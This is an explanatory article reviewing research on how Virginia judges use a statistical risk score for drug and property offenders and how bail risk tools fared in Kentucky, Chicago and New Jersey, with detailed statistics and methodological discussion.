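# How judges use risk scores: the research of Brandon Garrett and John Monahan

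## Virginia's risk score for drug and property offenders, 1994 to 2016

Brandon Garrett is a law professor at Duke University and directs its Center for Science and Justice. John Monahan is a psychologist on the University of Virginia's law faculty. He drew on more than 40 years of research into violence risk when he turned to criminal sentencing, according to Williamson in *As Congress Considers Sentencing Reform, What is the Role of Risk?* Garrett and Monahan wanted to learn what judges do when a statistical instrument rates a convicted person as unlikely to reoffend. Scholars had argued at length over whether such instruments predict accurately and whether they worsen racial disparities, but few had checked whether judges follow them. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) called this the least explored question in the literature. They studied it mainly in Virginia, the first state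 to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines. The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the empirical work.

Risk assessment estimates how likely an outcome is from factors that precede it and correlate with it. The factors need not cause the outcome. For example, age is a risk factor if 19-year-old thieves return to court more often than 50-year-old ones, even though being 19 does not make anyone steal. At sentencing, the outcome is usually recidivism, or reoffending.

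Any such estimate will sometimes be wrong. A false negative is a person rated low risk who goes on to commit a crime, and a false positive is a person rated high risk who would not have committed one. Everyone notices a false negative if the crime is serious enough, but false positives are very hard to detect because a person in prison cannot prove that he would have obeyed the law outside.

### How prediction left sentencing and came back

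American sentencing once depended heavily on prediction. A judge would set a range, say three to five years, and parole officials would later choose a release date within it based on whether they thought the prisoner would reoffend. From the mid-1970s, states turned toward retribution, the view that a sentence should be punishment for the crime already committed. Judges now had to fix the length of the sentence at the outset and base it on that crime, which left little room for prediction. States returned to prediction when they began looking for people they could safely keep out of crowded prisons. Garrett and Monahan report that by 2020 almost half the states used a risk instrument in at least some sentencing decisions.

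The return needed a theory, because a forecast is of no use to anyone who thinks punishment should depend on blame alone. Garrett and Monahan concede that a judge with a purely retributive view is correct to see risk assessment as incompatible with it. Most reformers took their theory from Norval Morris, who proposed "limiting retributivism" in *The Future of Imprisonment* (1974). *Assessing Risk* (2019), a shorter account that Garrett and Monahan wrote for judges, describes it as the most influential of the hybrid theories. Under this theory, desert sets a ceiling on the sentence, and perhaps a floor. Any sentence within those limits is "not undeserved", and a judge may weigh other things, including risk, in choosing one. Suppose a theft deserves anything from probation to two years in prison. A low risk of reoffending may bring the sentence down to probation, but even a very high risk cannot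 justify a third year.

### Building the score

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and lengthened prison terms for violent offenders. Both changes would increase the prison population, so the legislature looked for ways to imprison fewer people convicted of nonviolent crimes. It assigned this work to a new agency, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission. The statute, as printed in Justia's *2014 Virginia Code* (2014), ordered the Commission to develop a risk instrument from a study of Virginia felons and to determine whether it was feasible, with due regard for public safety, to place 25 percent of eligible offenders in alternative sanctions.

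More than a quarter of Virginia's drug and property offenders already received probation or another sentence without incarceration, according to *Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, 2002), an evaluation that the National Center for State Courts conducted in partnership with the Commission. Read literally, the legislature's 25 percent target had already been met, so the Commission took it to mean a quarter of those who would otherwise be in state prison or local jail.

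Its staff examined the records of 2,013 fraud, larceny and drug offenders who had left prison or jail between July 1991 and December 1992, and checked which had a new felony conviction by the end of 1995. Using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once, they identified eleven characteristics associated with reconviction and converted their weights into points. Four were sex, age, marital status and employment. Two were whether the offender had acted alone in the current crime and whether there were additional offenses. The other five were recent arrest or confinement, prior criminal record, prior drug felonies, prior incarceration as an adult, and prior incarceration as a juvenile.

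Race also predicted reconviction, but the Commission regarded it as "a proxy for social and economic disadvantage" and left it off the form. If the staff had left race out of the analysis too, factors correlated with it would have taken on part of its weight. They therefore estimated the equation with race included and then set its coefficient to zero. This made the predictions somewhat less accurate but kept the other weights relatively free of racial influence.

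The Commission set the cut-off to meet the legislature's target. In the historical sample, sending everyone with nine points or fewer to an alternative sanction would have diverted 25 percent of the felons otherwise bound for prison. Fewer than one in eight people with such scores had been convicted of a new felony within three years. The Commission considered false negatives, people scored as low risk who go on to reoffend, the worse kind of error because they endanger the public, and it chose a cut-off that kept them rare.

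The risk score is a checklist that anyone can add up by hand, and it does not use machine learning. The statistical work took place before the checklist reached the courtroom, and the points stay the same from case to case until the Commission issues a new form.

Three judicial circuits began using the checklist in December 1997, and the pilot had grown to six by March 1999. Ostrom and colleagues found that people with higher total scores reoffended more, whether reoffending meant a new arrest or a new conviction. They estimated that diversion in the six circuits had a net benefit of $1.2 million. The state gained $3.1 million, while local governments, which paid for many of the alternatives, lost $1.7 million. They recommended using the checklist statewide after another check of its factors, and in 2002 the Commission extended the instrument, by then called the Nonviolent Risk Assessment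 (NVRA), to felony larceny, fraud and drug cases throughout Virginia.

### From worksheet to sentence

Virginia's sentencing guidelines are a set of worksheets. Section A determines whether the guidelines recommend prison. Section B recommends probation or jail for offenders who avoid prison, and Section C gives the length of the prison term for the rest. The NVRA is Section D. A probation officer or prosecutor fills it in only if the main offense is a drug, fraud or larceny felony and the earlier sections recommend prison or jail. Offenders are ineligible if they have a past or present conviction for a violent felony or sold an ounce or more of cocaine. Many first offenders never reach Section D because the guidelines already recommend probation for them.

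If the score is low, the judge receives a recommendation for an alternative sanction alongside the ordinary guidelines sentence. The form does not specify which alternative. The statutory list includes fines, community service, electronic monitoring, boot camp and local jail, so an offender who goes to jail when the guidelines recommended prison counts as diverted. If the score is too high, the original recommendation does not change.

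The recommendation is advisory. The Commission counts a judge as complying with the guidelines whether the low-risk offender gets the alternative or the original prison or jail term, so a judge could disregard Section D in every case and still have a perfect compliance record. During the pilot, the Commission asked judges to give a reason when they declined a recommended alternative, but in nearly two-thirds of those cases they gave none.

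This invented case uses the real points that Ostrom and colleagues report for the pilot version. Daniel is 19, single and unemployed, and a court has convicted him of felony larceny. Section A rules out prison, Section B recommends jail, and the probation officer turns to Section D. Daniel starts with nine points because he is an unemployed, unmarried man under 20. If nothing else on the form applies to him, he qualifies for an alternative, since nine is the highest score that qualifies. If police had arrested him seven months earlier over something else, the points for a recent arrest would put him over nine, and the jail recommendation would stand. An older, married man with a job and the same arrest would start lower and might still qualify.

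Judges and probation officers in the pilot circuits complained about this. They accepted that young men like Daniel reoffend at high rates, but thought this group most needed the services that an alternative sanction can bring. The Commission replied that it did not want to recommend high-risk people for diversion, and that judges remained free to divert anyone they chose.

The evaluation gave the complaint some statistical support. Ostrom and colleagues followed 555 diverted offenders for about two years on average and found that sex and prior record predicted recidivism, but employment, marital status and age were not significant predictors. This was a rather weak test, because judges had already selected these people for diversion, partly by age and record, and such selection can hide a real relationship. Still, the evaluators advised the Commission to reconsider employment and marital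 status, along with the two factors about the current crime.

The version in force after 2012 omits all four. For larceny, it has five factors: age, sex, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the offender was under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time of the crime. The drug worksheets replace legal restraint with arrest or confinement in the previous twelve months and add juvenile adjudications. Daniel's age and sex would still count against him, but his joblessness no longer would. Some scholars object on constitutional grounds to using sex as a factor.

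### The 2012 validation

The revised form came out of a study that the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2012) presented in its annual report, using large new samples of eligible offenders. Recidivism again meant a new felony conviction within three years of release. Among drug offenders, 12 percent of the low-risk group and 44 percent of the higher-risk group reoffended by that measure. Among larceny and fraud offenders the figures were 19 and 38 percent. Garrett and Monahan also report how many people fell on each side of the cut-off, which makes it possible to restate the results for 100 offenders of each kind:

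| Per 100 offenders | Low risk | New felony conviction | Higher risk | New felony conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 63 | 8 | 37 | 16 |
| Larceny and fraud | 43 | 8 | 57 | 22 |

The score separates higher-risk from low-risk offenders, and it does so better for drug offenders than for property offenders. The higher-risk group's recidivism rate is nearly four times the low-risk group's among drug offenders, but only twice among property offenders. When preparing the instrument for statewide use, the Commission had aimed for a low-risk group in which about 85 percent would have no new felony convictions. In 2012, low-risk drug offenders exceeded that target and low-risk property offenders fell slightly short.

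In the table, most people in the higher-risk groups had no new felony conviction (21 of the 37 drug offenders and 35 of the 57 property offenders). "Higher risk" means only that a person belongs to a group more likely to reoffend than the lower-risk group, so reading it as "will reoffend" would be wrong more often than right.

The recidivism rate depends on how it is measured. Of 962 people who left Virginia prisons in 1993, 49 percent were arrested again within three years, but 22 percent had a new felony conviction. The Commission counted only new convictions, so its percentages are better for comparing groups than for estimating how many people broke the law again.

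### The leading example

In 2017 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, revised the sentencing provisions of its Model Penal Code. It urged states to develop instruments for finding offenders of unusually low risk, so that courts could spare them prison or give them shorter terms. The drafters described Virginia as "the leading innovator among American states" in this use of risk assessment.

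It is easy to see why. Virginia publishes its form, where some states rely on commercial software whose workings defendants cannot inspect, and the Commission had tested it on Virginia offenders and then tested it again. The score also works in one direction only. A low score can bring a sentence down, while a high one leaves the guidelines recommendation where it was, so that nobody receives a recommendation for extra years on the strength of a forecast. This fits limiting retributivism well, and it suits the statistics too, since the drafters thought attempts to identify low-risk people succeed more often than attempts to identify dangerous ones. (It does not dispose of the complaint about young men. Missing out on a discount for being 19 is still a cost of being 19.)

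The drafters also relied on a long line of research showing that statistical predictions outperform human judgment in nearly every setting studied. In Virginia, however, judges still make the decision, whether or not they read the prediction. However accurate the NVRA may be, it can keep people out of prison only if judges act on it. Garrett and Monahan observe that critics of risk instruments had assumed that judges apply them uniformly.

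Early evidence suggested that judges did not always follow the score. Ostrom and colleagues found that judges in the pilot circuits diverted 270 of the 485 people who scored nine points or fewer, or 56 percent, and also diverted 404 people who scored higher. Commission figures from 2005 to 2010 show that about half of low-risk offenders received an alternative sanction. But nobody had looked carefully at how individual judges used the score, or asked them why, until Garrett and Monahan obtained the records for fiscal year 2016. Most low-risk offenders that year had received no alternative sanction.

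## What sentencing records and judges revealed, 2016 to 2019

Virginia's Sentencing Commission received 23,713 guidelines worksheets in fiscal year 2016. Garrett and Monahan counted 8,443 people among them who were eligible for the NVRA, and 7,416 of these had a completed score. Their sentences were as follows:

| | Low risk | Higher risk | All scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an alternative sanction | 1,433 (42.2%) | 941 (23.4%) | 2,374 (32.0%) |
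| Received none | 1,963 (57.8%) | 3,079 (76.6%) | 5,042 (68.0%) |
| Total | 3,396 | 4,020 | 7,416 |

Low-risk offenders were nearly twice as likely as higher-risk ones to receive an alternative. This does not prove that judges were acting on the score. A judge could learn an offender's age, sex and record without ever opening the form. A 45-year-old with one old conviction is a good candidate for leniency with or without a worksheet. (Other researchers later tried to isolate the effect of the score itself.)

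Judges departed from the score in both directions. They gave no alternative to 1,963 people who qualified for one, and they gave one to 941 people who did not. Four in ten of the alternatives went to people who did not qualify. If judges had followed the score exactly, the number of alternatives would have risen by 43 percent, to 3,396, but those 941 people would have faced the original prison or jail recommendation.

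Virginia met the legislature's 25 percent target only if higher-risk people are counted. Low-risk people who received alternative sanctions made up 19 percent of everyone scored. Including the higher-risk people who received them raises the figure to 32 percent, but the instrument was meant to divert the people least likely to reoffend.

Some of the numbers in the article's text do not match its table. The table is the better guide, because *Assessing Risk* also gives 7,416 as the number of people with scores. The 3,396 low-risk people were 45.8 percent of those 7,416, but the text gives that as their share of all 8,443 eligible people. The text's count of 6,787 forms received does not match the table either. The text also calls the higher-risk group "violent offenders", although a violent felony conviction makes a person ineligible for the NVRA.

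### What counted as an alternative

Judges moved nearly half of the low-risk offenders who received an alternative (680 of 1,433) from state prison to a local jail. This group made up 20% of all low-risk offenders. Another 22% received an alternative that did not involve this move, and the remaining 58% received no alternative.

The number who avoided incarceration may be lower than 22 in 100, because judges sentenced 159 low-risk people to "time served", which means they had already spent the length of their sentence in custody.

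Most people received several sanctions at once, so the categories add up to far more than 1,433. The most common sanction was supervised probation, which judges imposed on 1,238 people. At least 485 of the 680 people who went to jail must also have received supervised probation, because the two groups add up to 485 more than the total. Judges ordered restitution for 496 people and unsupervised probation for 314. They ordered substance abuse treatment for only 284, or 8 percent of all low-risk offenders, and sent 15 to a drug court.

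Jail is still a lighter punishment than prison. The jail terms were a year or less, while the median prison sentence for drug and property crimes in Virginia was 30 months. Garrett and Monahan also point out that relatives can visit a local jail more easily. But the 30-month figure covers everyone who went to prison for these crimes, including people with long records. A low-risk offender would probably have received a shorter prison sentence, and so gained less from going to jail instead.

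### Differences between judges

Judges varied widely around the statewide average. Among the 99 judges in the analysis, one gave alternatives to 7 percent of low-risk offenders and another to 85 percent. For higher-risk offenders, the rates ranged from zero to 60 percent. A low-risk offender who came before the strictest judge was less likely to get an alternative than the average higher-risk offender in the state.

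The use of alternative sentences also varied by location. Virginia groups its 120 circuit courts, which try felonies, into 31 judicial circuits. Among circuits with at least 40 eligible defendants, the share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative ranged from 22 to 67 percent.

Some of this variation between judges is luck. Suppose a judge sentences 30 low-risk people a year, and each has a 42 percent chance of being diverted. By chance alone, the judge's yearly diversion rate would fall between about 25 and 60 percent in 19 years out of 20. The judges with rates of 7 and 85 percent were well outside that range, so unless they had very few cases, they were probably sentencing differently from their colleagues.

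Judges may have had good reasons to differ, since they see different defendants and have different local programs to choose from. Garrett and Monahan take no position on how much consistency would be ideal. But two people with the same score could expect very different treatment depending on the courtroom, even though the instrument is part of a set of statewide guidelines.

### What the judges said

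Garrett and Monahan presented their findings to the Sentencing Commission in April 2018. The Associated Press, in *Reports*, summarized Garrett as saying that many judges do not consider low risk when sentencing. Most of the judges who answered the researchers' survey said that they did consider it.

The survey went by mail to all 161 circuit judges between November 2017 and January 2018. It was anonymous, and the state's chief justice, Donald Lemons, wrote a cover letter encouraging judges to take part. Eighty-five judges, or 53 percent, replied. Garrett and Monahan know of no statewide survey of judges with a higher response rate.

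Eight in ten of the judges surveyed thought that the sentence for a drug or property crime should depend partly on the risk of another crime, as well as the seriousness of the current one. About 78 percent were familiar with the NVRA. Three-quarters always or usually considered its results, and about half of all respondents did so always or almost always. Yet only four of 84 relied mainly on the score when judging whether someone would reoffend. About half gave equal weight to the score and their own experience, and about a third relied mainly on experience.

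These answers are compatible with the sentencing records because a judge can consider a score without following it. For example, two judges might each sentence a bookkeeper who has a low score but stole from an elderly employer for two years. One counts the score in her favor but decides that the betrayal outweighs it. The other would like to send her to a treatment program but finds that the county has none. Both can truthfully say that they always consider the NVRA, and both add to the 58 percent of low-risk cases without an alternative.

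Other judges, 12 percent according to *Assessing Risk*, were uncomfortable with risk assessment at sentencing or preferred their own judgment. One told the researchers that he or she paid very little attention to the worksheets, and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Such confidence in personal judgment is not limited to Virginia. Garrett and Monahan cite a small, unrepresentative survey by Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt of 137 judges in 37 states, many of whom thought they could assess risk more accurately than a statistical instrument could. The research behind the Model Penal Code's endorsement of risk assessment gives that belief little support.

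The survey's obvious weakness is that 76 judges did not reply. The share of all circuit judges who always or usually considered the score could be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of those 76 did, to 87 percent, if all of them did. Judges who ignore the score are probably less likely to answer questions about it, so the true share may well be below the 75 percent that the survey found. Anonymity encouraged candor, but it also prevented the researchers from comparing each judge's answers with that judge's sentences.

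The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission supplied the sentencing data, and Judge Edward Hogshire, whom its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) lists as chairman, also helped. Neither this help nor the Charles Koch Foundation's grant seems to have softened the results, which were unflattering to the state's best-known sentencing reform.

### Training and written reasons

Virginia gives judges little training on the NVRA. When Garrett and Monahan asked the Commission for its training materials, they received two slides from a 26-slide presentation for new judges. The slides contain a brief description of the instrument and notes that alternative sanctions are possible and that following the recommendation is discretionary. Judges receive no further training on it. Virginia appeals courts do not review a failure to follow the guidelines, so judges do not risk reversal for ignoring the instrument.

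Better training could help the fifth of respondents who were unfamiliar with the instrument. It would probably change the behavior of the others less, because they already knew about the instrument and mostly accepted that risk should count.

In the survey, judges also gave their views on a stronger measure that would require them to explain in writing why they declined to give a low-risk offender an alternative. About 60 percent thought this would increase the use of alternatives, but 65 percent opposed it, so at least a quarter of the judges opposed the rule even though they expected it to work.

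The judges said they objected to the paperwork. One estimated that each explanation would take three to ten minutes and called the requirement "an unnecessary drag on our criminal dockets." At ten minutes each, explaining all 1,963 refusals in fiscal 2016 would have taken about 327 hours statewide, or roughly two hours per judge. That seems too little to be their whole objection, and some judges may also dislike having to justify a decision that the law leaves to them.

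### Lawyers and plea agreements

When a low-risk offender receives no alternative, the decision may not have been the judge's. In 39 percent of the cases with a completed NVRA, the prosecution and defense had signed a written plea agreement. Such an agreement may settle the sentence, leaving the judge only to accept or reject it. The score may then arrive too late to affect the outcome. Some of the variation between judges may therefore come from differences between prosecutors.

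Plea agreements were even more common, at 62 percent, in the 1,027 eligible cases that had no NVRA on record. Prosecutors had prepared the sentencing paperwork in 83 percent of those cases, compared with 53 percent of the cases that had a form. Of the people without a recorded score, 408 (39.7 percent) received an alternative sanction, close to the rate for low-risk offenders. Garrett and Monahan suggest that lawyers may sometimes have considered the NVRA while bargaining even though nobody filled it out.

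For *Risk assessment in sentencing and plea bargaining*, Monahan, Metz and colleagues (2019) surveyed all prosecutors and defense attorneys in 14 of the 31 circuits. Most of the 70 respondents cited statistical risk estimates at least "sometimes", both in sentencing hearings and in plea negotiations. That is a low threshold and a small sample, but the finding shows that the score can influence a sentence before a judge sees the case.

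Defense attorneys were much more averse than prosecutors to using risk assessment. The researchers had not expected this difference, which seems odd at first because a low NVRA score can only help a defendant. They interviewed 30 attorneys to find an explanation. Prosecutors saw the general public as their client, while defense attorneys saw the particular defendant as theirs. Prosecutors were also more likely to believe that past behavior strongly predicts future behavior. A defense attorney trying to persuade a judge that a client has changed may have little use for a form that counts the client's past convictions.

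Prosecutors and defense attorneys were equally likely to think that the NVRA was no more valid than their own professional intuition. The 2012 validation does not directly refute them, since it compared reoffending in two groups and did not test the score against lawyers' predictions. But no lawyer had checked their intuition against thousands of case histories, as the Commission had done with the score.

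### Nowhere to send people

Many judges said they did not use alternatives because there were too few of them. Seventy percent of survey respondents rated local options such as outpatient drug and mental health programs as "less than adequate", and another 5 percent called them "virtually non-existent". Three-quarters said that having more options would change how they sentenced. One judge wrote that several counties in the circuit had no inpatient treatment. Another reported a thirteen-week wait for a first interview with the local mental health service.

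Judges could volunteer for an interview by returning a postcard included with the survey, and 24 were interviewed. According to *Assessing Risk*, the interviews also pointed to the lack of local treatment as a major constraint on alternative sentencing. The volunteers were a self-selected group, about one in seven of the state's circuit judges. But Jeffrey Shook and Rosemary Sarri had found a similar constraint in an older survey of juvenile courts in four states, where judges were especially likely to override risk and needs assessments if community and residential placements were scarce.

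A judge is more comfortable blaming the county's budget than admitting to ignoring the worksheet, so the researchers checked the claim against sentencing records. In *Judicial Reliance on Risk Assessment in Sentencing Drug and Property Offenders* (2019), Garrett, Alexander Jakubow and Monahan tested what they called the treatment-resource hypothesis, which holds that low-risk offenders are more likely to receive alternative sentences where more treatment is available.

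They measured treatment with data from the state's behavioral health department on 40 Community Service Boards, which oversee public mental health and substance abuse services on behalf of local governments. For each judicial circuit, they calculated the number of people served, the capacity of the services, and their cost, all per resident. Circuits that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, which gave the researchers some confidence that all three reflected the same thing. Among alternative sentences, they counted only those without jail time, because a judge does not need a treatment program to send someone to jail instead of prison.

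*Assessing Risk* reports that the likelihood of a nonjail alternative was 44 percent in the circuits with the fewest treatment resources and 71 percent in those with the most.

These percentages make sense as shares of the low-risk offenders who received some alternative, 53 percent of whom received one other than a move from prison to jail. They cannot be shares of all low-risk offenders, because only about 22 percent of that group received such an alternative. If this reading is right, the result is mainly about the kind of alternative people received. Where treatment was plentiful, judges who had decided on an alternative more often chose one in the community. It does less to explain why 58 percent of low-risk offenders received no alternative.

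A correlation across circuits also cannot show that treatment programs caused the difference. Places that spend heavily on mental health care may be richer or more urban, or have prosecutors and judges who are more willing to keep people out of jail. Any of these could produce the same pattern even if the programs had no effect on sentencing. Sentencing could also raise the treatment numbers, since people whom judges send to treatment are counted among those receiving it. That effect is probably small, because judges ordered substance abuse treatment for only 284 low-risk offenders statewide. A better test would follow the same circuits before and after they received new money for treatment.

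The judges' statements make a causal link more plausible than the correlation alone would. They named the shortage before the researchers tested for it, and the records then matched what the judges had said. Garrett, Jakubow and Monahan call treatment resources "one explanation" for the variation, which seems about right. A shortage of clinics can help explain why circuits differ, but not why two judges in the same circuit, with the same programs available, would sentence similar people differently.

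## Later tests in Virginia and in bail courts, 2018 to 2026

In fiscal 2016, low-risk offenders in Virginia received alternatives nearly twice as often as higher-risk ones, but that gap might have existed without the NVRA. To learn whether the score changed any sentence, a researcher has to compare otherwise similar people whose worksheets made different recommendations.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, and the economist Jennifer Doleac found two such comparisons in the years around July 2002, when the NVRA went statewide. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that judges responded to the score, but that it brought no detectable gain in public safety and did not reduce incarceration. An earlier draft with the same title (Stevenson and Doleac 2019) describes the tests in detail.

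### Either side of the cut-off

An offender who scores just below the cut-off gets a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and one who scores just above it does not. Their records are nearly the same, so if sentences change abruptly at that point, the tick is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It would fail if the officials filling in the form adjusted the points to help particular defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this. Age, sex, race, offense, recent convictions and the guidelines sentence did not change abruptly at the cut-off.

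Sentences did jump at the cut-off. In the 2019 draft, people just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. In the published article's online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report nearly the same estimate for sentence length and also give the difference as 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error is wide, from under a week to more than three months.

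So the recommendation did keep some people out of custody, but only about six of every 100 near the line. This effect was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk people who received an alternative fell from between 45 and 50 percent in the early years to between 35 and 40 percent in the later ones, up to 2017. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or judges tried the score and did not find it useful. By 2016, the year that Garrett and Monahan studied, the score may have been changing few sentences, so much of the difference they found between low-risk and higher-risk people may have existed even without it.

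### Before and after adoption

The cut-off test covers only people near the cut-off. To estimate the effect on everyone, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the NVRA with those who were not, in the two years before statewide adoption and the two years after. A general change in Virginia's courts should affect both groups, so a change among only the eligible defendants would suggest that the instrument caused it. They excluded the pilot circuits, which had used an earlier version of the instrument.

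In the appendix, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the incarceration rate of eligible defendants rose by 1 percentage point relative to other defendants, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any fall within the margin of error is smaller than 1 percentage point. The legislature had hoped to divert a quarter of eligible defendants.

The score kept some people out of jail but left the total where it was, apparently because judges also reacted to the empty box. On paper, a high score does not count against a defendant, but some judges seem to have read the missing tick as a warning and given prison or jail to people they would once have diverted. In the 2019 draft, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The instrument had looked well suited to limiting retributivism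 because it was designed only to reduce punishment, but in court it worked in both directions.

Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders can only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, yet Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after its adoption. They suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score if anything went wrong, an explanation several judges had given them.

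The draft found a rise of about 1 percentage point in the share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing. In the appendix, the estimate is 0.8 points and no longer statistically significant. When the three years run from release, the rise is 1.6 points and is significant. One measure among several is not enough to conclude that the NVRA increased crime, but none of these estimates shows the reduction that would be expected from moving jail beds from low-risk to high-risk people.

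One reason is that reoffending is hard to predict. In randomly chosen pairs of one person who was later reconvicted and one who was not, the version of the NVRA used until 2013 gave the reconvicted person the higher score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Stevenson and Doleac used machine learning to build their own instrument from many more facts about each case, including race, and its figure was 59 percent, so the checklist was about as accurate as the records allowed. The 2019 draft also found no evidence that adopting the revised form changed incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or recidivism.

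### Leniency toward the young

Judges departed from the score most over age. On the 2002 statewide form, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous terms of incarceration added nine. But Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give an alternative to people under 23 than to older people with the same score and the same guidelines sentence. This held for both low-risk and higher-risk people. The judges in the pilot who complained about defendants like Daniel evidently acted on that complaint.

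Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and so, many think, less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges were pursuing this aim and had not simply misjudged the risk. They also tested whether judges departed from the score because they had noticed dangers it missed. If so, a second risk estimate built from more of the record should have helped to predict the departures, and it did not. (A judge may still notice things in the courtroom that appear in no record.)

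Even with this leniency, the NVRA led to harsher punishment for young defendants. After its adoption, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent, both relative to older defendants. In the appendix, estimates of the incarceration effect over shorter and longer periods range from 4 to 5 percentage points.

The draft simulates what would have happened if judges had fully followed the risk score, and finds that incarceration of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. Across the four definitions of compliance in the appendix, this relative increase ranges from 8 to 16 points. Because these figures are relative, incarceration of the young could still fall. If every low-risk person had gone free and judges had kept their discretion over everyone else, incarceration would have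 fallen by 19 points overall. Combining the relative and overall estimates suggests a fall of roughly 10 points for the young and 22 for everyone older. Incarceration of the young rises in absolute terms only in the two versions that also set higher-risk people's sentences by their score and guidelines recommendation, which removes the leniency that young people with high scores now receive.

The published abstract lists less incarceration as a benefit of strict adherence and longer sentences for youth as a cost. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the study as also listing "a small increase in recidivism" as a cost. It uses the case to argue that a prediction of reoffending can be a proxy for only one of the goals of a sentence.

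These results support Garrett and Monahan's main point, that judges use the score unevenly and often set it aside, but they complicate the explanation. Garrett and Monahan put much weight on poor training, unclear risk information and scarce treatment. But better training or clearer risk information will not change the decision of a judge who already knows that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and spares him because of his age. Scarce treatment may also explain less than judges said. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) noted that diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties, where one would expect more programs.

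### Race in Virginia

The NVRA does not include race, but its scores differ by race. In the 2019 draft, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than Black defendants with the same guidelines sentence. Prior incarceration, sex, employment and marital status contributed most to the gap. The revised form omits employment and marital status.

Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable statewide change in racial disparities in sentencing from the instrument, though they could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in Black defendants' sentences relative to White defendants'. A likely reason is that judges were already harsher on Black defendants. In the appendix, Black defendants' sentences were roughly an eighth longer than White defendants', even among people with the same score and guidelines recommendation and after adjusting for differences between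 judges. In the abstract of another 2019 draft, they wrote that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was White.

Results differed among the judges who responded most to the score. Stevenson and Doleac measured the jump at the cut-off for each judge and looked at the half with the larger jumps. Among these judges, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to White defendants' after adoption. Their likelihood of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, but that estimate was not statistically significant at the usual level. Sorting judges this way is imprecise, and judges who respond to a score may be unusual in other ways. The researchers called the result "a red flag" and declined to generalize from it.

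The result is still awkward for anyone who wants judges to follow the score more closely. The simulations are inconclusive, because the effect on Black defendants' relative incarceration ranges from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 3 across the appendix's four versions of full compliance.

### Bail in Kentucky, Chicago and New Jersey

A judge at sentencing may reasonably decide that a low-risk thief deserves jail. At a bail hearing, the defendant has not yet been convicted, so punishment is not a legitimate aim, and the judge should consider only whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime. If Virginia judges set the score aside mainly because of their views about what offenders deserve, bail judges should be much more likely to follow risk scores.

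A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment mandatory and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for this group by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by only four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of these defendants.

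Garrett and Monahan rely on a separate study by Stevenson of more than 1.5 million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. In 2013 the state supreme court adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a publicly available points instrument that estimates the likelihood of missed court dates and new arrests. Release rates rose again and then fell again. Over the whole period, Stevenson found no meaningful change in arrests before trial and an increase in missed court dates.

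Kentucky had also tried the measure that most of the surveyed Virginia judges opposed, requiring judges to give a written reason when they imposed cash bail on low- or moderate-risk defendants. Some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". Reasons that short take little work to write and do little to constrain judges. One prosecutor opposed releasing defendants and had bumper stickers printed that read "Catch and release is for fish not felons."

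In Chicago, a journalist reviewed more than 1,500 cases in 2016 and found that judges had gone against a new bail instrument 85 percent of the time. They required bail from 98 percent of people charged with gun possession, while the instrument recommended it in about 5 percent of those cases. Given that gap, the judges were probably following their own policy on guns, regardless of individual scores.

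Fear of blame may explain more of this than retribution does, because voters are far more likely to hear about a judge's false negatives than false positives. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints its own. Stevenson and Doleac think this helps explain why New Jersey fared differently, since its governor appoints judges and two successive governors supported bail reform.

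New Jersey uses the PSA, as Kentucky does, and its pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Garrett and Monahan's article gives the fall as 55 percent, which is roughly the 2018 population as a share of the 2016 population. By the article's own counts, the fall was about 44 percent. Garrett and Monahan suggest that it came from a more structured process that gives judges a framework for the decision along with the score. That is plausible, but New Jersey also overhauled its money bail system in the same reform, so nobody can say how much the PSA contributed. Kentucky had very different results with the same instrument.

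The Kentucky evidence on race is less reassuring than Garrett and Monahan's summary of it. They report that Stevenson found no detectable effect on racial disparities. In their 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac write that the research on bail, including Stevenson's own, documents an increase in these disparities, largely because some regions took up risk assessment more than others. Both descriptions can be correct, because if judges in mostly White counties relaxed bail the most, the statewide gap would widen even if every county treated its own Black and White defendants alike.

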